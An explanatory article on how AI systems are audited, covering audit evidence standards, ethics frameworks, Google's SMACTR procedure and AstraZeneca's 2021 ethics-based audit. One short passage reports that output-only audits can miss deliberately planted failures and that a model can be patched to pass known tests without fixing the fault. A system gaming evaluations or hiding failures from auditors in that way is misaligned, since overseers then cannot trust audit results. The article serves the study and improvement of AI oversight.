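# AI ethics frameworks and audit logs as evidence in audits of AI systems

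## What an audit of an AI system is and what counts as evidence

An audit is an independent comparison of evidence with a stated norm, called the audit criterion. The criterion can be a law, a technical standard, a contract or, under the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), an organisation's own policies. ISO also defines an audit as systematic and documented, and auditors report findings of conformity or nonconformity with the criterion.

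An audit of an AI system applies this procedure to the software, which has often learned from data, to the organisation that develops or supplies it (the provider) and to the organisation that uses it (the deployer). The criterion is sometimes an ethics framework, which is a set of ethical principles together with the procedures, forms and reviews meant to put them into practice. Many companies and governments now have one. AstraZeneca's 2021 audit, for example, used the company's own ethics principles as the criterion.

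Mökander's *Auditing of AI* (2023) dates modern auditing to 1844, when the British Parliament required company directors to give investors audited accounts. The word "audit" is also used in safety work, where auditors check whether a business follows its own policies and the law. Social scientists use "audit study" for a kind of field experiment. In one, researchers answered job advertisements with similar résumés under white-sounding and black-sounding names, and the white-sounding names drew 50 percent more callbacks.

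AI auditing has borrowed from all of these, so the term covers very different kinds of work. A process audit uses documents, interviews and records to examine how an organisation builds and governs its systems. A technical audit tests the system itself by examining its outputs, data, code or model. Mökander found that researchers working on the two approaches seldom talk to each other, and argued that a workable AI audit needs both.

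### Computer auditing and its general controls

IT auditing is much older than the auditing of AI ethics. *Ethics-based AI auditing* (Laine, Minkkinen and Mäntymäki, 2024) treats AI auditing as a subfield of IT auditing, in which the auditor collects evidence on risks and controls. A control is a procedure or technical measure meant to prevent, detect or correct a failure.

The most basic controls in a computer system are IT general controls, which apply to the whole computing environment rather than to one application. They include access rights, which determine who can read or alter a program and its data, and change management. Typically, a second person must test and approve a programmer's new version before it goes into use, and the system records who did what and when.

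Most of the other evidence in an AI audit depends on these controls. If developers can edit the database of approvals, a developer may have entered an approval in November and dated it March. *AS 1105* is the audit evidence standard of the PCAOB, the US body that oversees auditors of listed companies. It requires auditors who rely on information the company produced to test its accuracy and completeness, or else test the controls over them, including any relevant IT general controls.

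Change management has more to cover in AI systems, because new training data, a new model version from the provider or a different cut-off score can change decisions even when the deployer's own code stays the same. *A Proposed High-Level Approach to AI Audit* (Piazzi, 2024), an outline published by the information systems auditors' association ISACA, therefore puts the controls over data in a separate phase, before the work on the algorithm.

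### What makes evidence good

Audit evidence is the information an auditor uses to reach a conclusion, including any that contradicts the organisation's account. Financial auditors judge it by relevance (whether it bears on the point at issue), reliability (whether it can be trusted, given its source) and sufficiency (whether there is enough of it). The PCAOB warns that more evidence of the same type cannot make up for poor quality, so hearing the same assurance from ten managers adds little to hearing it from one.

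The PCAOB generally considers evidence more reliable when it comes from a knowledgeable source outside the company rather than from inside it, and when the auditor obtains it directly rather than second-hand. Asking staff is never enough on its own to show that a control works. Watching them perform it is better, but this covers only that moment, and people may behave differently with an auditor in the room. The auditor can also independently repeat the procedure, which the PCAOB calls reperformance.

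Evidence the auditor gathers is preferable to evidence the auditee supplies, because the auditee has an interest in the outcome and chooses what to hand over. An auditor who picks the cases and runs the test removes that choice and knows exactly how the result was produced.

In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024), who carry out such audits at the firm BABL AI, prefer that the auditee run the tests and the auditor verify them. They argue that an auditor who designs a test and then judges its rigour is assessing their own work. Verification is also cheaper when an organisation runs hundreds of algorithms. The auditor still does not rely on the auditee's word, and may inspect communication logs or watch staff run a calculation again. This seems a reasonable compromise for arithmetic, but it is weaker where the auditee chose the data,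 because repeating a calculation correctly on a favourable sample gives the same favourable result.

### Three roles of an ethics framework

An ethics framework can play three roles in an audit, which are often confused. It can be the criterion, when the auditor checks whether the organisation followed its own principles and rules. It can be a source of evidence, because its procedures produce forms, minutes and sign-offs. It can also be a control, a safeguard meant to stop bad systems, so the auditor has to test it.

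In an invented example, a city housing office uses a model to decide on applications for emergency rent grants. The office's ethics framework requires an ethical risk assessment, a documented review of one AI system against the framework, before any system goes live. The auditor finds the completed form, dated 3 March and signed by the project lead, with a "yes" beside the question of whether the team checked for unfair outcomes.

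The form is good evidence that somebody recorded a review and, if access to the filing system is properly restricted, of the date. It is weak evidence that anyone ran a check, because the "yes" is the project lead's own statement. The form does not show whether the grants were fair.

Suppose the auditor obtains the office's 1,000 decisions since launch. The model approved 300 of the 600 applicants under 60 (50 percent) and 120 of the 400 older applicants (30 percent). The form would look the same if both rates had been 50 percent, so it cannot help the auditor tell whether the rates differ.

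Unlike the form, the gap is evidence about the system, but it does not by itself prove unfairness, since the older applicants may have had smaller debts. The strength of the evidence also depends on the number of decisions. With 50 decisions instead of 1,000, the same two percentages could easily have occurred by chance.

*Record Sufficiency* (2026) argues that a record's content and organisation matter, not only its existence. If the housing office had noted which groups it compared, the data it used, the result and the limit it checked the result against, the auditor could have repeated the check.

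An auditor testing the framework as a control also asks whether the review has ever delayed or changed a system, and who can refuse a launch. For the oversight of bias in hiring tools, Lam and colleagues ask for an accountable party and a clear definition of its duties, both of which many organisations could produce quickly. They separately ask for evidence that the party carried out those duties.

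A single organisation can write the criterion, run the control and supply the forms. An audit under these conditions may still be useful, but it supports only a narrow conclusion. The auditor can report that the housing office followed its review procedure, but cannot conclude from this that the grants were fair.

### Four questions of rising difficulty

It helps to split "is this system ethical?" into four questions, each harder to answer than the one before.

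1. Is the framework well designed?
2. Did the organisation follow it?
3. Does the system behave as the documents describe?
4. Are its effects acceptable?

Auditors assess design mostly by reading carefully for gaps, such as systems the rules don't cover, reviewers who lack the technical knowledge to review, and forms on which answering "no" has no consequence. In *Designing Ethical Systems By Auditing Ethics*, Scarpino (2023) proposes focusing the audit on the review process, arguing that organisations and cultures differ too much for any single moral outlook to serve as the standard. Scarpino suggests checking, among other things, who sits on the review team, whether the team understands the system and the people affected, and whether its decisions and their outcomes are recorded.

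To find out whether staff followed the framework, the auditor needs records of particular cases. An auditor who starts from the filed forms and looks up each system will miss any system for which nobody filed a form. The auditor therefore also has to list every system in use, which software contracts and cloud bills can help with, and check whether each one has a form. This second check tests what auditors call completeness, meaning that every event that should have been recorded was recorded.

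How the auditor chooses a sample limits what the auditor can conclude. If the auditor draws 60 system releases at random from a long list and finds a genuine approval for each, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 5 percent of all releases lack one. If the auditor instead picks 60 releases because they look suspicious, the PCAOB does not allow the auditor to project the results to the rest.

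An AI system can be bad even if its compliance record is perfect, because staff may follow a weak procedure exactly. Mökander draws the same lesson from safety auditing, where box-ticking can create a false sense of security and so increase the danger. Auditors therefore need technical tests to check whether the system behaves as documented, using the version in use and cases like those it handles in practice.

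Effects are the hardest to audit because they depend on people as well as software. A caseworker may overrule the housing model, or may stop reading the files because the model seems reliable. Some of those affected never appear in the data, such as people who were put off by the application form and never applied. Measurements also can't determine what is acceptable. The auditor can establish approval rates of 50 and 30 percent, but someone must decide beforehand how large a gap is tolerable and which reasons would justify it.

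Definitions of ethics-based auditing in the literature differ in what the audit assesses. Laine and colleagues contrast a definition that starts from a system's negative impact on people's rights and interests with one based on whether an organisation's behaviour is consistent with its principles or norms. An audit of the second kind can find no problems even though the system is harming people, if the principles don't cover that harm.

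### Turning a principle into a verifiable claim

An auditor cannot test a claim as vague as "our systems are fair". By 2020, more than 80 AI organisations had published principles, but outsiders could seldom tell whether anyone was following them. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) proposed that developers earn trust by making verifiable claims. A verifiable claim is a statement precise enough to be false, for which people can bring evidence and arguments about how likely it is to be true. In the report's examples, an auditor could check a promise to follow specified data-usage protocols, but a promise to act in line with society's interests is far too broad.

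Brundage and colleagues point to Claims, Arguments and Evidence, a method from the nuclear, aviation and defence industries for connecting a claim with its support. A claim is an assertion about the system. Evidence is the factual basis for the claim, such as test results or design records. The argument is the explanation of why the evidence supports the claim.

The housing office could convert its fairness principle into the claim that, in every quarter, the approval rate for eligible applicants aged 60 or over is at least 80 percent of the rate for younger eligible applicants. The evidence would be the log of all decisions, joined to verified dates of birth. The argument would be that the log is complete, the dates are right, and "eligible" means the same for both groups. If all 1,000 applicants in the example were eligible, the ratio is 30 divided by 50, or 60 percent, so the claim fails.

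Weaknesses tend to be in the argument from evidence to conclusion, where they are easy to miss. For example, if an earlier filter rejects some applications before they reach the model and the log doesn't record them, the conclusion may be wrong even though every figure in the calculation is correct.

Lam and colleagues similarly require that audit criteria let the auditor form an unambiguous opinion from the available evidence. They acknowledge that setting such criteria involves choices. In hiring, the "positive outcome" could be an interview or a job offer, and the two can give different results. The housing office could have counted grants approved, money paid or days of waiting, and its 80 percent limit is also a choice. The auditor should therefore examine how the organisation got from the principle to the claim, as well as whether the claim holds. Some of the principle is always lost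 in the process. Respect for an applicant's dignity, for example, is hard to express as a ratio, and Brundage and colleagues concede that not every important claim can be verified.

### The documents and logs an auditor works with

Six kinds of evidence turn up in most AI audits.

| Evidence | What it contains | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Model card | A developer's short description of a model: intended uses, test results, known limits | Whether the results hold for this deployer's users |
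| Datasheet | The origin and content of a dataset, and how its makers collected and labelled it | Whether the model trained on that version of the data |
| Impact assessment | Foreseeable harms, affected groups and planned safeguards, usually from before launch | Whether the safeguards exist and work |
| Test report | Methods and results for one version of a system on one date | Later versions, and tests that nobody ran or reported |
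| Interviews | Staff accounts of how the work really goes, shortcuts included | Whether the accounts are accurate |
| Audit log | A time-stamped record of events, normally written automatically while the system runs | Events outside the logging, and people's reasons |

The written documents vary widely in depth. Canada's federal impact assessment for automated decisions had 51 questions on risk and 34 on mitigation when *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) described it. A model card may fit on a page or two, and *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) rates it well below full records of training and testing. The fuller records often do not exist. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) reports that developers who work on several projects at once tend to regard documentation as slow and optional,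 and that many organisations lack effective logging.

Unlike forms, logs don't depend on someone remembering to fill them in. But they typically don't show who agreed to a change or why. For example, a log might show only that the housing model's cut-off score moved from 0.60 to 0.70 at 16:12 on a Tuesday. An audit trail adds the missing information by linking audit logs to human decisions, such as approvals and waivers, so that an auditor can reconstruct the history. Some trails, including a 2026 design for language models, are also tamper-evident, which means that later changes to a record leave detectable traces. This doesn't help an auditor find events that were never logged.

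Verma and colleagues define auditability as the capacity of an AI system to be independently assessed against ethical, legal and technical standards throughout its life. Auditability differs from explainability because an auditor can check approvals, data sources and error rates even for a model whose inner reasoning nobody can explain.

Cobbe, Lee and Singh introduce reviewability, which concerns the records, in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (2021). They divide an automated decision process into commissioning, model building, decision-making and investigation, and ask what people should record at each stage so that others can review both single decisions and the whole process. Commissioning is easy to forget, but in the housing case an auditor may learn more about the outcome from the memo in which the office first decided to automate grants than from the code.

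### Who audits, and with what access

An auditor can work only with what the organisation lets them see. With "black-box" access, the auditor can only send inputs to the system and study its outputs. For the housing model, the inputs could be pairs of invented applications that differ only in the applicant's age, much like the résumé experiment. Cen and Alur regard black-box access as the minimum for a meaningful audit. It exposes no trade secrets, the same test works on different systems, and the auditor can be certain that the result comes from the system. They accept that it reveals nothing about a developer's intentions or whether they follow good practice.

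Casper and colleagues think a model's outputs alone give an auditor far too little evidence. An auditor can't try every input, and so may miss rare or deliberately planted failures. A developer who knows the tests can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. Access to the model's internals ("white-box" access) lets the auditor search for failures more efficiently, study the mechanisms behind them, and retrain the model slightly to check for hidden harmful abilities.

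Another kind of access is to company records, such as code, training data, internal test results and details of how the deployer uses the system. These records can matter more than the model's internals. For example, full access to the housing model's parameters would not reveal that caseworkers overrule it mainly for younger applicants.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, because Cen and Alur also expect many audits to need more than a system's outputs. The papers still differ on scale. Cen and Alur doubt that anyone can tailor a deep inspection to every system, and would use a statistical test to determine how much evidence a given audit needs. Like a court, the test starts from a presumption. If the auditor presumes that the system complies, the burden of proof falls on whoever says it does not.

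*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for audits of the most advanced AI developers, which show how much the auditor's access matters. At the lowest level, the auditor has a few weeks, relies heavily on the company's statements and cannot detect a gap between documentation and practice. At the next level, the auditor spends months, draws mainly on direct evidence and can find such gaps in the areas examined. The estimated price rises from $300,000–$600,000 to $1 million or more. A buyer of the cheaper audit learns something about the framework's design and the system's behaviour, but very little about whether staff followed the framework.

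Internal auditors, who belong to the organisation they examine, usually have the best access and the least credibility outside it. External auditors come from outside the organisation, but sources differ on which of them count as independent. Cen and Alur reserve "third-party" for auditors whom the audited organisation does not hire, such as regulators and journalists, while ISO also uses it for commercial certifiers. Lam and colleagues accept an auditor paid by the auditee if there are strict safeguards against conflicts of interest. It therefore helps to know who paid for an audit before reading its conclusion.

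Verma and colleagues point out that an external audit after launch may come too late, when harm has already spread. An internal team can step in before release, but it may have to report to the managers whose launch it would delay.

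## Google's internal audit procedure, 2020

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart et al., 2020) sets out a procedure that a company's own staff could use to audit an AI system before launch. Eight of the paper's nine authors worked at Google. The procedure was one of the earliest attempts to turn a company's ethics principles into an ordered file of audit documents. It is called SMACTR after its five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. An artifact here is any document or record the work produces.

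Auditors judge a system against the company's own list of AI principles. Raji and colleagues acknowledged the complaint that such lists were vague, but in 2020 there was no agreed standard to use instead. They dealt with the vagueness by having auditors look for failures. An auditor who can't test whether a system "is fair" can still list the ways it might treat people unfairly, test for them and rank them. They also wanted to separate this work from ordinary quality assurance, because a reliable system can still do harm, just as a power plant can run steadily while polluting its surroundings.

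Raji and colleagues illustrated the procedure with an invented consultancy, Company X, and two invented clients. Evidence on how such procedures work on real systems comes from later researchers, who adapted this one, criticised it or built their own.

### The five stages and their documents

Raji and colleagues specify the documents in this table. The last column is an inference from what those documents contain.

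| Stage | Documents | Who produces them | What an auditor could check later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Statement of principles and product requirements; ethical review of the intended use and social impact assessment | Product team (first two); auditors (last two) | Who took part in the review, and whether they foresaw the harms that later appeared |
| Mapping | Stakeholder map, system overview, interview transcripts, first list of possible failures | Mainly auditors, using interviews and the product team's records | Who worked on what, and whether staff accounts match the documents |
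| Artifact collection | Model cards, datasheets and design documents; a checklist of what should exist | Product team; auditors (checklist) | Which documents were missing when testing began |
| Testing | Test results and an ethical risk chart | Auditors | Whether the tests cover the listed failures and give the same results again |
| Reflection | Mitigation plan, final risk analysis, design history file, audit report | Auditors and engineers (plan); auditors (risk analysis and report) | Whether the team carried out the plan before launch |

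During scoping, the auditors do little work on the system itself. They read about the product's purpose, look for similar products elsewhere and ask who could be affected. Raji and colleagues want independent experts and members of marginalised groups to take part in the review, because developers may not notice the assumptions they build in.

The interviews in the mapping stage matter because performance figures don't show the choices behind them. A team that tunes a model to miss fewer cases usually gets more false alarms, and deciding which error is worse is a value judgment. The interview transcript may be the only record of why the team chose as it did.

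The checklist in the third stage is a limited test of whether the documents for one system are complete. Raji and colleagues expected gaps, and suggested that auditors could require the product team to write missing documents afterwards, or could write the documents themselves. This may help the next team, but it produces poor evidence, because a document written for the audit records what people now remember, or wish they had decided. An auditor who wrote the document also cannot independently verify it. Lam and colleagues later raised the same self-review problem about auditors who design their own tests.

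Raji and colleagues took their advice on checklists from aviation, where checklists are routine. They recommend avoiding yes/no questions and instead asking designers to describe how they assessed a risk. The project lead in the housing example could not have answered the question about unfair outcomes with just "yes" on such a form.

US law requires medical device makers to keep a design history file showing that they followed set procedures at each step of development. Raji and colleagues proposed a similar file for algorithms, which would point to the evidence that the team followed the company's principles and that the benefits outweigh the risks. A reader should be able to reconstruct the key decisions from it. The file is an early form of audit trail, but people have to assemble it by hand, so it contains only what they thought to keep.

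### Failure modes and effects analysis

The auditors compile their list of failures using an engineering method called failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA). Engineers ask how each part of a design could fail, what would cause the failure and what its effects would be. They then rate the failures and deal with the worst ones first. The method is common in aerospace, chemical engineering and medical devices, but in 2020 Raji and colleagues knew of no one who had applied it to the ethical risks of a large AI product.

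In Google's procedure, the auditors rate each failure by likelihood and severity, and combine the two into a label of high, mid or low. They base severity on the social impact assessment and the interviews, and likelihood on adversarial testing, in which they choose inputs that might make the system fail.

Tests on inputs chosen to confuse a system don't directly measure how likely it is to fail in ordinary use. If it fails on 30 of 100 such inputs, the rate among ordinary users could be far lower, or it could be higher for a group the testers didn't think of. A likelihood rating based on these tests is better suited to ranking failures than to predicting how often they will happen.

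Engineers often add a third rating, for how easily a failure could go unnoticed, and multiply the three numbers. *Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications* includes a worked example. An unstable model scores 3 for occurrence, 8 for severity and 10 for detection (a high score means the failure is hard to spot), which makes 240. Human error in interpreting the data scores 3, 10 and 4, which makes 120.

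Without the detection rating, the order reverses, and the human error (30) ranks above the unstable model (24). Auditors who use only likelihood and severity may therefore rank a silent failure too low. This omission is serious for an AI system because noticing a failure depends largely on logging and monitoring, which are controls an auditor can test.

### From principle to decision: a smile detector

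Happy-Go-Lucky, one of Company X's invented clients, runs photo booths and wants a camera that takes the picture when the customer smiles. Raji and colleagues chose this example because the stakes look trivial. The relevant principle is "Justice, Fairness & Non-Discrimination".

At the scoping stage, the worst outcome anyone can foresee is an annoyed or excluded customer. The mapping stage identifies who might be excluded. The detector may not respond to people who smile differently, including some autistic people and people from cultures with other norms about smiling in photographs, in which case the product would exclude them by design.

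During artifact collection, the auditors read the datasheet for CelebA, the set of face photographs used to develop the detector. The set looks balanced by gender, at 58.1 percent women and 42 percent men, but only 22.1 percent of the faces belong to people over 46, and a single skin-tone group accounts for 85.8 percent. The model card includes a warning that a client might take a smile as proof that someone is happy.

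The auditors then test the detector with images meant to trigger the failures on their list. In the example, it performs worse for some underrepresented groups. The paper gives no error rates, but suppose the detector missed 2 in 100 smiles from younger customers and 15 in 100 from those over 46. The auditors might call the likelihood high and the severity low, because the customer only goes without a photo, and label the risk "mid". In the other invented project, a tool that screens for child abuse, a child could die if the tool missed a case, so even a rare failure would deserve the top label.

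Company X could approve the photo booth once certain conditions are met. The team could retrain the model on more varied faces, treat a smile only as a pose, leave the automatic trigger off unless the customer switches it on, and tell customers how the company stores face data. Company X might delay or cancel the child abuse tool, partly because the team may be unable to carry out the safeguards the tool would need.

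An auditor who opened this file later could check most of the conditions, such as whether the trigger is off by default. The auditor could not check whether retraining had made the detector fair enough, because the example sets no limit on the gap between error rates. Raji and colleagues expect engineers to ask how close to equal the rates must be, and reply that ethics could develop tolerances as safety engineering has. Until a company sets a tolerance, auditors cannot tell from the resulting list of improvements when the system complies with the principle.

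### Access without independence

Raji and colleagues defend internal audits mainly because a company's own auditors have access to training data and earlier versions of the model. These auditors can trace a failure to a design decision and have the decision changed before launch.

The auditors work for the company whose product they are judging. Raji and colleagues concede that this makes it hard to stay objective and that an audit can become an exercise in reputation management. They answer in part that a fixed and thorough procedure gives the result legitimacy. They cite surveys of tax auditing, in which a settled method was among the most effective ways to get companies to respect the findings. The comparison is not very convincing, since a tax inspector works for the state and can compel payment, while an internal auditor may have to persuade a superior.

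"Closing the AI Accountability Gap" asks auditors to be mindful of their own biases and the organisation's. The advice is sensible, but nobody could verify that an auditor had followed it.

"Closing the AI Accountability Gap" argues more convincingly that internal audits are only one of several checks, as in aviation and pharmaceuticals, and that external auditors can use the documents afterwards. This would work if outsiders received them, but in the procedure as written, the auditors report mainly to people inside the company.

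The procedure also starts only after a company has decided to audit a system, and Raji and colleagues do not address how the company should choose which systems to audit. The problem of completeness therefore remains, because a company could finish all five stages for its photo booths and never audit the child abuse tool.

### What later researchers did with it

*How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* reports that Liu and colleagues adopted the procedure's five stages for medical AI, for use by both developers and the organisations that buy their systems. The scoping review *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) includes a published audit of a system that detects hip fractures in emergency patients.

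Lupo, Vo and Locke (2026) argue in *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* that a file of documents is the wrong basis for an audit. They compared thirteen audit and assurance frameworks, including Google's, and found that they relied on documents and lacked automation and continuous monitoring. The criticism is fair, because a file completed in March cannot show how a system behaves in June. Their ranking of the frameworks deserves less weight, because they devised the benchmark themselves and then gave their own framework its "posture-ready" rating.

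Benbouzid, Plociennik and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic auditing*, doubted whether a company that picks its own principles can find out whether its system "is really ethical". They also wanted a procedure that external auditors could use at any point in a system's life. They adapted its three phases (planning, fieldwork and reporting) from IT auditing. The auditors choose which steps of the system's development to examine, then draw their questions from a list that a European Commission expert group wrote for trustworthy AI. The researchers tried the procedure on two systems from members of their own consortium, so these pilots were not independent audits either.

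The first system recommends a ranked list of settings for a complex safety component, and an engineer picks one and enters it by hand. The system was close to market, but by the time of the audit some of the data and models from its development were no longer accessible. In the published record of the pilot, nine entries are marked "not known". They include the evaluation metrics and all five entries about the model, from its specification to its quality assessment, even though the model was one of the auditors' chosen focus areas.

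Operational logging was also missing. The main ethical question was whether the engineers still used their own judgement, but nobody recorded which setting they chose. There was therefore no way to tell whether they took the top recommendation every time, which would have made the human check a formality. Benbouzid and colleagues recommended logging the choices and having other engineers review them. They also suggested an experiment to test whether engineers would still pick the top item if the list were shuffled.

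The second pilot covered the vision system of GARMI, a robot that helps elderly people at home. During a rehabilitation exercise, the robot reads the patient's face and stops if the expression indicates pain. The gap was almost the reverse of the first pilot's. The project had already done extensive ethical analysis, with interviews and focus groups, but was at too early a stage to have enough records of data and models to audit. GARMI therefore had good material for the scoping stage of the 2020 procedure but almost nothing for the testing stage. The auditors could tell the team what to start recording, which is probably the most useful thing an audit can do at that point.

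### Trials in 2025 and 2026

In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) built on the Google procedure but designed theirs for outside assessors. The assessors interview everyone from executives to users, collect data, code and documents, and grade each stage of a system's life on a four-step scale. They grade the process and its outcome separately. The researchers tried the procedure on a tool for tagging business documents at a large private firm, where they interviewed four people, and on a tool for allocating housing assistance at a public agency, where they interviewed seven.

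The interviews revealed details that a model card would be unlikely to contain. The firm had built the tagging tool partly to show that it was doing something with AI, and its designer described it as "building something that no one was asking for". It never went into use. At the housing agency, three successive teams had worked on the model, and one user struggled to recall work from long before. Such turnover is a good reason to keep a design history file from the start, since interviewers can't learn the reasons for a design decision if everyone who knew them has left.

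Documentation standards were also weak, and a leader on the tagging project said that no central team set them. Kim and colleagues did not collect the data, performance results or documentation for either system, so the trial tested the interviews much more than the grading of outcomes. Outsiders may still struggle to get access. One of the six experts they consulted could not imagine any organisation the expert had worked with agreeing to such an assessment.

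*Development of effective methods and tools for the auditing of AI algorithms* (Brand, Hoffmann and Van der Merwe, 2025) presents a framework for supreme audit institutions, the bodies that audit a government's spending. The auditor sets the purpose and scope, determines the risk category, then works through questions on data, privacy, bias, robustness, transparency and human oversight, scoring each area from 1 to 5. Some questions are the yes/no kind that Raji and colleagues warned against, such as whether the system is safe from tampering.

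A desk exercise applied the framework to a system that supports decisions on short-stay visas at the Dutch foreign ministry. It used the government's public algorithm register and a fact sheet, and involved no contact with the ministry. It found no information on the training data, data quality, bias tests or robustness tests. The register mentioned impact assessments but not their findings.

Brand and colleagues acknowledge these limits, but one of their conclusions goes beyond the evidence. They write that a formal risk assessment "is missing and needs to be conducted". They could establish only that the public documents did not include one, and the ministry may have had one on file. Their favourable findings call for the same caution. They judged human oversight of the system to be appropriate based on the ministry's own description of it. They had not watched an official decide a visa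 application or seen a log of how often officials departed from the system's advice.

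## AstraZeneca's audit against its own ethics principles, 2021

Researchers used small pilots or desk exercises to try most of the procedures that came after Google's. In late 2021 AstraZeneca, a drug company with more than 76,000 employees, hired an outside firm to audit how it governed AI in practice, and let two academics observe the audit.

The audit assessed AstraZeneca against its own ethics principles, which makes it an ethics-based audit. *Ethics-Based Auditing to Develop Trustworthy AI* (Mökander and Floridi, 2021) defines ethics-based auditing as a structured process for assessing whether the behaviour of an organisation, process or piece of software is consistent with relevant principles or norms. These usually require more than the law does. Mökander and Floridi also want the auditor to make sure that the company has asked itself the right questions, which is a looser job than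 a financial auditor's.

Their paper appeared in February 2021, months before AstraZeneca's audit began, and listed 16 constraints on such audits. One was that auditors may lack the access or information they need to evaluate a system.

### From five principles to ten statements

AstraZeneca's board published its Principles for Ethical Data and AI in November 2020, after more than six months of work, including consultations with staff and outside experts. The company's business areas operate independently, so each could decide how to govern AI as long as it kept to the principles. *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (Mökander and Floridi, 2022) describes four company-wide initiatives that supported the principles. AstraZeneca wrote a compliance document and an online playbook for developers, created a board to review high-risk uses along with an internal advice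 service, and commissioned the audit.

The compliance document listed two statements under each of the five principles. The table gives a shortened version of one statement per principle, and its last column is an inference about what an auditor would need.

| Principle | One of its two statements | Evidence that would help to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Private and secure | We use data in ways compatible with their intended use | Consent terms and data licences, compared with access logs |
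| Explainable and transparent | We make assumptions clear and document algorithms appropriately | Design documents for a sample of systems |
| Fair | We endeavour to use robust, inclusive datasets | The make-up of the training data, compared with the patients concerned |
| Accountable | We apply governance in proportion to a system's impact and risk | A list of systems, their risk levels and the reviews each received |
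| Human-centric and socially beneficial | Humans oversee the system and answer for its benefits | Named owners, and records of people overruling the system |

An auditor can use these statements to decide what to examine, which is harder with the word "fair" alone, but most of them are too imprecise to verify. A company can keep a promise to endeavour to use inclusive datasets even if it never succeeds in using them. "Appropriately" and "in proportion" leave the auditor to decide how much is enough. The statement on proportionate governance is the closest to being testable, but testing it requires a list of the company's AI systems, which AstraZeneca did not have.

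### Checking the statement on datasets

To examine the statement on datasets, the auditors asked how staff had collected, cleaned and processed the data.

In a hypothetical case, a team training a model to read lung scans starts with 10,000 patients, of whom 3,000 (30 percent) are over 75. While cleaning the data, the team drops every patient whose file lacks a recent kidney test. This removes 1,800 of the older patients and 700 of the younger ones, leaving 7,500 patients, of whom 1,200 (16 percent) are over 75. When an auditor asks how the team cleaned the data, a developer replies that they removed incomplete records. The answer is true and sounds like good practice, but the auditor can't learn from it that the share of older patients has almost halved.

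The auditor would need the counts by age before and after cleaning to support the statement, and proof that the model now in use was trained on this version of the data. The auditor would also need to know the ages of the patients whose scans the model will read, since a dataset can only be inclusive relative to a particular population. Error rates for each age group would show whether the shortfall mattered. AstraZeneca's auditors did not review any datasets in detail. They could establish that staff explained their data coherently and had documents to match, but not that the data were inclusive.

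The audit got less far with systems from outside suppliers, because neither AstraZeneca nor the auditors could see all the data that the vendors had used for training. When asked about training data in one audit meeting, a participant said, "We don't have access to that data", and added that attempts to get it had failed and that the auditors would have to ask the external partner.

Mökander and Floridi conclude that the same requirements must apply to the systems a company buys and those it builds, because otherwise it may outsource its sensitive projects. They recommend adding ethical criteria to existing procurement processes. For an auditor, the useful addition would be a contract clause that gives the buyer a right to see how the supplier made the training data. The buyer has to secure this clause before signing, because customers have little leverage afterwards.

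### Interviews and documents, but no technical tests

The audit reviewed AstraZeneca's overall governance of AI and included in-depth reviews of selected projects that developed or used it. The auditors assessed whether the company's processes were sound and complete, and how far different parts of the company followed them. AstraZeneca's internal audit department coordinated the work, and a large professional services firm carried it out. The intended readers were decision-makers inside the company.

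The auditors interviewed key decision-makers and read sample documents. They asked open questions rather than using yes/no checklists, and followed up on the answers. For example, they asked what evidence could show that a system is "fair" or "robust". Mökander and Floridi thought the best moments came when auditors and in-house experts debated how to measure a model's properties.

The auditors did not run technical tests on individual AI systems or review source code, datasets or model outputs in detail. This surprised some of the staff. One complained that the discussion covered only basic assumptions and the completeness of documents: "I don't see what this has to do with AI?"

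Mökander and Floridi defend the choice on the grounds that a process audit requires less access to trade secrets and can improve systems a company has yet to build, whereas a test of a finished model assesses what has already been built. They accept that such an audit can verify claims about a company's quality management but not about the effects of AI systems over time. That seems the right reading of the evidence, since the audit could help show whether AstraZeneca's framework was well designed and whether staff followed it, but not whether any system behaved as its documents described.

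The debates about measurement are harder to defend as auditing. Mökander and Floridi conclude that the main purpose of metrics is to prompt ethical discussion and inform design choices, not to decide whether a system is ethical. Such discussion may well improve a product, but an audit has to end in a finding on whether a criterion was met, and it can't do that if auditor and auditee are still working out what "fair" should mean.

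The audit took 14 weeks and about 2,000 person-hours, roughly one employee's working year. Putting the principles into practice took far more work, with about four full-time staff on it through 2020 and 2021. The approaching audit also affected what the auditors would find. Managers began telling their teams about the principles, and business areas had a reason to set up procedures they could show to the auditors. One interviewee worried that preparing for the audit was crowding out the aim of doing the right thing. A procedure that is only a few weeks old doesn't show how the company governed AI earlier in the year, even if the procedure is good, so an auditor in this position should check when each document was created.

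### Where the account of the audit comes from

Mökander and Floridi followed AstraZeneca for 12 months. They joined weekly meetings, read working documents and sat in on the auditors' sessions with staff, all online because of the pandemic. They also interviewed 18 people for one to two hours each, taking notes instead of recording, and found new interviewees through earlier ones. They do not name the audit firm, with which they signed a non-disclosure agreement.

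AstraZeneca funded the studentship that supported Mökander's doctoral research, though the university administered the money. The two academics disclose this and acknowledge that such funding can push researchers towards findings the sponsor wants. A shorter companion paper, *Challenges and Best Practices in Corporate AI Governance* (Mökander, Sheth and colleagues, 2022), has five authors, three of whom worked in the AstraZeneca office that drove the roll-out.

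These ties cast more doubt on the study's favourable remarks about the audit than on the gaps it reports, which a sponsor would have little reason to publicise. Finding interviewees through other interviewees also introduces bias, because people who had never heard of the principles were unlikely to be recommended. The study describes how the audit went, but not its conclusions or whether AstraZeneca met any of its five principles.

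### The business chose the projects

AstraZeneca had no complete inventory of its AI systems, so the auditors depended on the business to identify and select the projects for the in-depth reviews. This dependence is the most serious weakness in the audit's evidence.

Suppose a company has 200 AI systems, and 40 of them never received a risk review. An auditor who draws eight systems at random has about a one in six chance of drawing none of the 40. That chance is high, but the auditor can calculate it and reduce it by drawing a larger sample. If managers nominate the eight, the auditor cannot calculate the chance of missing the problem, and learns nothing about the other 192 systems even if all eight have perfect files.

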